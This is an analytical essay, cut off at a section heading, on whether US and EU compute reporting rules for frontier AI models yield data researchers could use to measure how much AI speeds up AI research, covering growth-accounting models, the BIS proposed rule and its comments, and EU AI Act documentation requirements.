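# Whether compute reporting rules for frontier AI models produce usable research data

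## What a study of AI's contribution to AI progress needs to know

Compute reporting rules are government requirements for AI developers to report how much computing power they use for their largest models and how they develop those models. Since 2023, such rules have appeared in a US executive order, the European Union's AI Act, and a California law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Over the same period, developers have begun using their own models to write code, run experiments and do other research toward the next model. If AI progress speeds up, some of the speed-up may come from AI doing the research, and some from the chips, money and people that companies keep adding. Could the reports that developers file with governments help show how much is due to AI?

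Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled this loop, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research institute Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, and they think it has been rising. Both numbers are uncertain, and AI companies hold the data needed to make them more precise: how fast training methods are becoming more efficient, how research budgets divide among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

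An attribution study divides a change in the pace of AI progress among its causes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in July that estimating how much progress came from AI also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and larger training runs.

### Training compute and R and D compute

The unit for all computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, under whatever counting rule applies. The final training run is the run, or set of runs, that produced the released model. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's final runs, it left out the "derisking runs" that a developer uses to test its plans beforehand. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses for research and development, including experiments,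 failed runs, models it never releases, final runs, and AI that works on research inside the company.

Final training runs use a small part of developers' R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The shares for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The final runs' shares would be higher if measured in FLOP instead of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more of the time and so get fewer operations per dollar. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% would become about 17.5%.

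A study that tracks only final training runs can record a fall in compute even as more compute becomes available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, at a time when continued data centre construction was increasing the computing power available relative to the size of training runs.

### The accounting formula

A common way to sort out the causes borrows a formula from the economics of growth:

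rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^a × (R and D compute)^b

Progress here means improvement in methods that lets a developer get the same result from less training compute, or a better result from the same amount. The exponents a and b set how much each input matters. With a at 0.55, doubling research labour while holding compute fixed multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. When the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. A researcher can use the formula to calculate how much the growth in labour and compute between two periods should have sped up progress, then compare that with the actual speedup. Any difference is due to AI or to other causes.

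This form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is a modelling choice that nobody has derived from the way AI research works, and its exponents are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the values 0.55 and 0.45 in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt also thought 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7, somewhat plausible, and trusted the form only while the inputs grow less than about thirtyfold.

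A hypothetical developer's rate of progress doubles while its research staff grows 1.5 times. The table shows two possibilities for its R&D compute.

| | R and D compute grew 3 times | R and D compute grew 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change in the rate of progress | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Factor from staff (1.5^0.55) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Factor from compute (3^0.45 or 1.5^0.45) | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| Factor the inputs predict | 2.05 | 1.50 |
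| Factor left over | 0.98 | 1.33 |

If compute tripled, staff and compute account for the whole doubling, leaving none to attribute to AI. If compute grew by a factor of 1.5, a factor of 1.33 remains. To supply that by making researchers more productive, AI would have to multiply their labour by about 1.7, since 1.7^0.55 is roughly 1.33. If the developer reports only that its latest final run was twice the size of the one before, the report is equally consistent with both columns.

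Growth of this order is realistic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though neither figure separates out research spending. The choice between the columns is also disputed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share of the speed-up reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drops from 80% to under half once growth in R&D compute is included.

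### How far the answer depends on the model

Other exponents give different results. With 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, the tripling of compute no longer explains all the progress, and AI would need to have multiplied labour by about 1.1. With 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, staff and compute would account for more progress than the developer made. In the second column, the factor left over is 1.33 whatever the split, but the labour multiplier needed to produce it ranges from 1.5 to 2.6.

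The shape of the formula matters more. Cobb-Douglas assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that degree. They used a more general formula in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at exactly 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The study looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

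The two estimates gave opposite results. With research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second estimate instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute, and the elasticity was −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs perfect complements.

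The results of the worked example would reverse if staff and compute were perfect complements, because research would go only as fast as the scarcer input allowed. If the developer started with the two in balance, tripling compute while staff grew 1.5 times would raise the pace only 1.5 times, since there would be too few staff to use the extra compute. That leaves a factor of 1.33, which AI could supply by acting as additional staff, whereas under Cobb-Douglas this case left nothing for AI. If compute had also grown only 1.5 times, additional staff of any kind, human or AI, could not have produced the doubling, because compute would have limited the pace.

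Better data would help researchers choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no data series for research compute. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

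Even with the right formula, the amount left over includes the effects of every cause that the inputs miss, not just AI's work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The best fit gave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a separate trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. A study that credited the whole amount left over to AI would be wrong here unless AI itself came up with reasoning models.

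The simple formula could also underestimate AI's contribution, because it ignores that ideas tend to become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this has meant that steady progress takes ever more research effort. Even if the remainder is zero, AI may have made a real contribution that offset the growing difficulty.

The word "due" is also ambiguous. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy them more compute, and if AI products earn more, the company has the money to do it. The formula attributes the effect of that growth to compute, while a study of causes might attribute some of it to AI. Researchers can't use reported data to decide which effect they should measure, but they need the same figures to measure either one.

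### Five inputs and one outcome

An attribution study needs five inputs:

1. final-run compute, by model and date
2. R and D compute, split by use
3. research staff
4. research spending
5. the extent of AI use in research

The study also needs dated scores for capability or efficiency, including those of unreleased models, as the outcome to explain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* give longer lists, but these six items are roughly the minimum needed for the accounting.

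The study needs final-run compute because a larger run makes a better model even without new ideas, and the study has to subtract that effect first. Greenblatt guesses that larger runs account for about a third of AI progress and better methods for two thirds. By that estimate, AI that let every employee work four times as fast would speed up progress in methods about 2.15 times, but AI progress as a whole only about 1.75 times. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model also uses final-run figures. If R&D compute and the size of the largest runs both triple, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

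A study needs to separate the R and D compute that runs AI labour from the rest. In the earlier example, a developer's R and D compute tripled, say from 100 units to 300. If 150 of the 300 now run AI agents that do research, and none did before, compute for everything else has grown only 1.5 times. A study that used the total would find no contribution from AI, while one that excluded the agents' compute would find the factor of 1.33. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two in their model for much the same reason.

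Sorting computing workloads by purpose is difficult. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every computing job and class it as serving customers, checking for misuse, internal use of models, research that raises capabilities, other research, or idle time. They admit that they cannot precisely define research that raises capabilities. Their scheme, designed to verify a slowdown, also puts internal coding agents in the same class as evaluations and the practice attempts that models make during training. Researchers measuring AI's contribution to AI progress would want the agents' computing use recorded separately.

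Whitfill and Wu's source for headcount did not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they had to assume a constant ratio between the two groups. Headcount is also a poor measure of what Greenblatt means by labour, which is how much faster the existing staff work. Greenblatt thinks hiring 50% more people is worth much less than having everyone work 1.5 times as fast. If that is right, the worked example overstates the new staff's contribution and understates AI's.

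Spending data could replace some of the guesswork about exponents. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that buys the cheapest mix of inputs spends on each in proportion to its exponent, so a developer that puts 45% of its research budget into compute and 55% into staff is behaving as if the exponent on compute (b) were 0.45 and the exponent on staff (a) were 0.55. The inference fails if the company cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, which may often be true. Still, a series of these budget shares would be better evidence than one person's judgement.

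The extent of AI use is the easiest input to misunderstand. A company that says "AI makes us four times as productive" might mean that it would do equally well without AI if its staff worked four times as fast, or if it had four times as many staff. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Or it may have calculated the figure from the share of code that AI writes. Greenblatt distinguishes these meanings and thinks they have very different implications.

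Even a well-measured gain in researchers' productivity does not produce an equal gain in the pace of research. In another July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast. Greenblatt's exponents give the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

METR calls capability scores a lagging measure of AI progress, because a research improvement shows up in them only once a finished model incorporates it. Public release adds a further delay, and some models may never be released. In April 2026 Greenblatt was trying to judge the speed-up from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that seemed much better than any publicly available model and that the company did not plan to release. A study that dates progress by public releases would put such a model in the wrong month or miss it altogether.

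The other possible outcome is efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. As one simple measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency at the frontier is much less well known. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli simulated whether software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration, and they did in 49% of runs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other parameters together.

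### When such data are usable

Even if a developer discloses a figure for every item on the list, researchers may be unable to do the calculation. The data are usable if they are defined consistently, reported repeatedly, comparable across developers and open to researchers.

A study first needs to know how each source defines its compute categories, because small differences in wording produce very large differences in the numbers. Whitfill and Wu worked from a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of nearly thirty, probably because "training" in the press report covered far more than the final runs of released models. Combining the two figures in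 one series would show a large shift in spending that never happened.

The study needs repeated measurements because it asks about change. A single measurement of R&D compute gives no growth rate. Showing that progress sped up takes at least three dated scores, so that the rate between the first two can be compared with the rate between the last two. In practice a study needs many more, because scores fluctuate from one model to the next.

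Differences in accounting also make companies' figures hard to compare. Denain and Wu had to use a different twelve-month period for each of their three companies, and Z.ai's figure covers only computing services bought from others, not its own hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest American start-ups. Anthropic pays for the computing when a cloud company sells access to its models, whereas Microsoft paid for it under its arrangement with OpenAI. Including or excluding this computing can change an estimate of either company's compute by around 10 to 25%.

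The last test is access. A report passes if researchers can work with its figures and publish their results, even if the figures themselves stay confidential. A report that only officials may read fails, however detailed it is, unless the officials do the study themselves. The best source Denain and Wu have found so far for spending on R&D compute is the filings companies make when they go public. These filings are meant for investors, and most developers have not yet had to produce them.

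## The US federal reporting requirement, October 2023 to January 2025

The earliest of the three sets of rules came from Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sent companies a survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

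The order, the survey and the proposed rule differed in legal force. The order instructed Commerce and affected companies only through Commerce's requirements. The survey was mandatory for the companies that received it. The proposed rule was never binding, but its text is the fullest public account of what BIS intended to collect.

### What section 4.2 required

Commerce had 90 days to act, according to the text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register. It had to demand information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. They had to report on three subjects:

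- current and planned work to train or develop such models, including the security measures that protect training
- who owns and holds the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company did in response

Until the government issued testing guidance, the third item had to include any tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events or help people make biological weapons.

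Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons. In practice, it relied on numerical thresholds, which Commerce could later change. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

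A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, but even at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a submission from a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, made a similar calculation and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, since that is roughly the speed needed to train such a model in three months.

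The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to keep US industry able to supply the national defence, and includes a power to demand information for studies of what that industry can do. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that section 4.2 stretched the law, whose traditional purposes are to boost production, build stockpiles and give priority to purchases of physical goods. BIS had argued the opposite in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could produce the largest models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

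The legal basis required BIS to justify each question by its relevance to defence. Neither the order nor the proposed rule mentions measuring how much AI contributes to AI research.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It later described the survey as mandatory for companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey". On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results".

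None of these official documents names a company that received or answered the survey. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in September 2024 that Commerce had already collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. Eight months after the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This was the closest it came to publishing a result, but outsiders can learn very little from a range that starts at zero, and BIS did not say that the estimate came from the survey.

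BIS also wrote that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". Its source was a tally that Epoch AI had published in April 2024. BIS therefore relied on outside researchers for a public figure on how many models were above the threshold, though it had been collecting confidential answers from developers.

BIS does not appear to have published the questionnaire. Some of its contents can be inferred from *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment by SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA objected to how the questions treated pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. It also described benchmarks that BIS collected to assess models' general performance, and warned that developers could game them and that the field would switch to others. If companies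 supplied those scores, BIS held some of the outcome data that an attribution study needs, at least for early 2024.

It is unclear whether the survey asked for total training compute. SIIA asked BIS to ensure that developers "measure and report training compute" consistently, and noted that since the survey came out, large AI companies had agreed on principles for counting it. This could mean that the survey asked for a figure, or only that companies needed a way to tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

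### The proposed rule, step by step

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have replaced the one-off survey with regular reports. It covered US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring or developing a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

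A company that decided in March to begin such a run in August would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notice covered plans up to 15 October. If it still planned to go ahead, it would have had to list the run again in the 15 July notice. Further notices were due on 15 October and 15 January.

After each notice, BIS would send the company questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to replace any notice or answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. Once a company had reported something, it would have to file for at least seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

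The cluster test changed slightly from the one in the order. BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. It also specified that the 10^20 operations per second should be counted "without sparsity". This excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers often advertise, which assume a chip can skip calculations involving zeros.

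The follow-up questions had to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth, other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS could add further subjects. The list left out the computing clusters that triggered a report, even though the order had required companies to state each cluster's location and total computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a fifth subject covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters (MIRI, 2024).

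All information companies submitted would be confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids the government from publishing or disclosing it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". The clause does not provide for access by researchers or set a date after which the information becomes public.

### Whether companies had to state their training compute

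Under the proposed text, a company would have had to report that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not by how much. The quarterly notice had to identify "applicable activities", and a training run counted as one if it passed the threshold. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations one year and another with 2 × 10^27 the next could have sent much the same notice both times. Researchers doing an attribution study could have learned from the notices that there had been two very large runs and roughly when they took place, but not that compute had grown tenfold.

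BIS could have asked for the total in its follow-up questions, because "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" covers it. But the proposed rule left the form of those questions to instructions that BIS would send each company after the company filed its notice, so whether BIS ever received the total would have depended on a questionnaire that the public might never see.

The definition of a training run was also unclear. The order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a model, while the proposed rule's applied to a "training run", which BIS defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including both initial training and later fine-tuning. A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good outputs. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations passes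 the order's threshold, but it passes the proposed rule's threshold only if the two stages count as one run. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, found the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to report (CCIA, 2024).

The rule would have left out most R&D compute because it targeted runs as large as final training runs. Each experiment usually uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, so even a thousand would not trigger a notice.

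Data on clusters could have filled part of the gap. BIS could have used the theoretical speed of every large cluster to calculate the most computing a developer could have done on its own large clusters in a quarter. A single cluster at the threshold could perform up to about 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. However, this ceiling would include computing used to serve customers. It would also miss smaller clusters and, unless BIS asked who used each cluster, those the developer rented from others.

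### The comments on burden, secrecy and scope

BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. Agencies normally answer comments when they issue the final rule, and BIS never issued one, so it never published its replies. But its notice had already addressed some of the objections, and some commenters disagreed with each other.

BIS had estimated that the rule's survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. SIIA, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce each divided this by 15 companies to get about 333 hours per company. All three said the real burden would be greater, but none gave its own estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the staff who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, build models, test them, forecast customers'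 demand for compute and give legal advice. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, so 333 hours is the lowest average consistent with its total. If only five had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted either annual or half-yearly ones. CCIA also asked BIS to give companies 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and to accept a short confirmation that a previously reported cluster was still running. BIS had promised in its notice that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the draft regulation allowed this only for companies with no reportable activities.

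Other commenters wanted faster reporting. MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right and that less than one every six months would be too few. It suggested tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run, and asked for notice within about a week if a company unexpectedly decided to start one. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to report unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with immediate security implications.

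The reporting interval matters for research. Companies would supply the minimum of three dated measurements within six months if they reported quarterly, but only after two years if they reported annually, and several new generations of models might appear in that time.

The trade groups wanted stronger confidentiality guarantees than BIS had offered. In its notice, BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and promised the protection of section 705, but it did not expressly rule out requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an exemption from the Act, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. SIIA and CCIA objected to sending such sensitive material by email, and SIIA proposed a secure online portal and an isolated system for storing the data. They also urged BIS to collect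 less.

MIRI agreed that some of the information needed very strong protection, especially the details of new training methods. But it argued that not all of it needed the same level, and proposed three tiers. The most sensitive material would get the strictest protection, test results could go to selected agencies and trusted partners, and the lowest tier would hold information that posed minimal risk if disclosed. This system could have let researchers use some of the data. MIRI did not say which tier should hold compute totals, and a company might well regard them as a trade secret.

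Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to consider public transparency when choosing its questions. It suggested asking about training data and test results, and said the answers could help the government deal with AI's effects on the economy and society. It also wanted BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with other AI companies and open-source developers.

One dispute over scope was whether compute should determine which companies had to report. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk because a smaller model can outperform a larger one. It wanted the requirement to depend on performance instead. MIRI accepted much of this criticism. It noted that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving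 about every eight months, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Still, it thought compute was the best measure available and wanted BIS to update the threshold regularly. A performance trigger would also have made the notices less useful for attribution studies. Under the proposed rule, every notice of a training run established at least a minimum amount of compute, which a notice triggered by performance would not have done.

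Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, which may have contributors in many countries and no clear owner. Mozilla gave the example of an American programmer who helps in their spare time with a project that later passes the threshold. It also asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a start-up may have a plan without the money to carry it out.

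Several proposals would have brought the reports much closer to what an attribution study needs. SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to follow the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, so that companies would measure compute in similar ways. BIS's draft settled one counting detail by treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to report the hardware they used for each covered run, and data centres to report the types and numbers of their chips. BIS could then have roughly calculated a run's training compute, given the run's length and an estimate of how efficiently the chips worked.

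MIRI's list came closest to the five inputs. It included:

- the chips in each cluster and any planned expansion
- the shares of each cluster's use that went to training, to running finished models and to work unrelated to AI
- recent breakthroughs in training efficiency
- how developers were using AI to speed up their own research

Even these answers would have left gaps. Splitting a cluster's work into training and running models does not separate AI agents doing research from AI serving customers. MIRI asked for "details" of AI's use in research without defining a measure, so companies could have answered with descriptions that nobody could compare.

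### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (U.S. Code, notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). This ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect the reports.

The rule was still a proposal at that point. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised, though the entry is based on a copy from November 2024. A later government list, the *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025, does not include it among the Commerce Department's completed actions. This suggests the proposal lapsed, but does not show whether BIS formally withdrew it.

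BIS's power to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act, and an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated that power to Commerce. Revoking Executive Order 14110 therefore removed BIS's duty to survey AI developers but not its power to do so. BIS would have had to rewrite the proposed rule, because the rule cited the revoked order as part of its authority and took its list of subjects from that order.

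The revocation also gave nobody a new right to see the answers that BIS already had, because section 705 protects information collected under the Act. There appears to be no public official account of whether BIS kept the answers, used them in a study or passed them to another agency. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, took a different approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models.

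There is no sign that any company's compute figure reached outside researchers through the survey. Whitfill and Wu, and Denain and Wu, had to work from sources such as press reports and company filings instead.

### How the US requirement scores

The table compares the information an attribution study needs (five inputs and one outcome) with the information the order or the proposed rule specifically named.

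| What a study needs | What companies had to report |
|---|---|
| Final-run compute | That a run exceeded 10^26 operations |
| R&D compute, split by use | Total power of each large cluster, with no split |
| Research staff | Not named |
| Research spending | Not named |
| AI use in research | Not named |
| Dated capability scores | Safety test results; the survey apparently also covered general benchmarks |

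BIS could have collected more than this. It planned to run the new survey under an existing programme of industry studies, and most surveys in that programme cover employment, financial performance, and research and development. Questions about research staff and spending would therefore have been routine. The AI questionnaire is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included them.

The requirement made reporting more consistent by setting a shared threshold and defining training, but it did not fully specify how to count compute. Comparisons would have been possible only among developers under US jurisdiction, which excluded Chinese companies that trained their models in China. Quarterly notices would have produced a regular data series, but they never began.

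The requirement fails the test of access unless BIS used the answers for a study of its own, and it has published none. Releasing the answers now would be of limited help, because BIS is known to have surveyed developers only once, in early 2024, and a single set of answers cannot show how fast their compute was growing.

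## What EU law makes developers record about training compute

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must record how much compute they used for training and keep the record ready in case officials request it. The US proposal would instead have required developers to report that a training run had passed a threshold.

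The duty applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. Researchers comparing 2026 with 2024 might therefore find no EU records for 2024.

### Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form

The Act lists what developers have to document in *Annex XI*. For every general-purpose model, the list includes:

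- the architecture and number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the training data, including its type, origin and number of data points
- the computing resources used for training, and the training time
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

The annex sets no units or precision for compute and gives only an example in brackets, "number of floating point operations". Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most advanced models, must also document how they evaluated the model and what results they got. Those results, together with the release date, come closest in the annex to the dated capability scores that an attribution study needs.

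The precise rules for recording compute come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, includes a form covering everything that signatories have to document. Signatories must update the documentation when something relevant changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's market release. A developer that has not signed still has to meet the requirements of Annex XI, but can choose its own units and rounding.

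Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The compute and energy items

The *Model Documentation Form* has a precise version of several items for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and a less precise version for national authorities.

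| Item | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days by type of chip, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months |
| Training compute | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | The same |
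| Compute used to run the model | Operations for a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures | The same |
| Parameters | Number, to at least two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion |
| Data points | Number, to at least two significant figures | Number, to at least one significant figure |

The training compute item is the most useful to researchers. Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, which is precise enough to show growth from one model to the next. An order of magnitude is too imprecise for this, because two models could differ severalfold and have the same entry.

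A developer must explain which period its training time covers. This matters because a 90-day run may have followed months of preparation. Chip-days are the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, so 10,000 chips running for 90 days make 900,000 chip-days.

A developer can enter "N/A" for training energy if a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but must then name what is missing. Developers describe their own method, and the form does not specify whether the figure includes cooling and other equipment in the data centre, so one company's figure in megawatt-hours may cover more than another's.

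For the item on running the model, the developer picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and reports how many operations it takes. A standard model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 405 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10^16 operations. This figure can't show how much AI labour the developer uses, because it would be the same whether the company's own researchers ran the model once or a billion times. According to a footnote in Oliver and Bommasani's chapter, the item is included because Annex XI requires developers to record energy consumption, and the item covers the part of the energy used in running a model that depends only on the model itself.

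### Which operations count

The form has a field for computation "used for training" but does not define the phrase. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define it, but for deciding which models pass the Act's thresholds. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The definition of training compute depends on whether the model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, it includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative total, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

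| Activity | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the large initial run | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named; mostly yes under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
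| Evaluations and red-team tests | Not required |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | Not required |
| Training a larger model to distil into this one | Not required |
| Training reward models, which score outputs | Not required |
| Abandoned runs | Not named; mostly not required |

Under the guidelines, developers add together the compute from pre-training and later reinforcement learning, without having to decide whether the two stages were one run. The US proposal left open how to count the two stages.

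The rules are less clear about how much of the compute for reinforcement learning to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer updates the parameters to favour the better attempts. Compute for the updates plainly counts, and compute for the attempts probably does too, since they resemble private synthetic data. In an example from the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

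Counting the compute used to generate attempts can make a large difference to the reported total. Learning from a token takes about six operations per parameter, and generating one takes about two. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, it spends 20 operations per parameter on generating attempts for every six on learning. Counting only the learning gives six, which is the right figure for a model without systemic risk. Counting both gives 26, which is probably the right figure for a model with systemic risk.

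Developers also have to infer how to treat abandoned runs. Suppose a developer stops a run halfway, discards the weights and starts again with better settings. The first run helped the final model only through what the staff learned from it, so the developer can leave out its compute. If the new run instead starts from weights saved during the first, the compute used to produce those weights counts.

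### Why the total is a poor substitute for R&D compute

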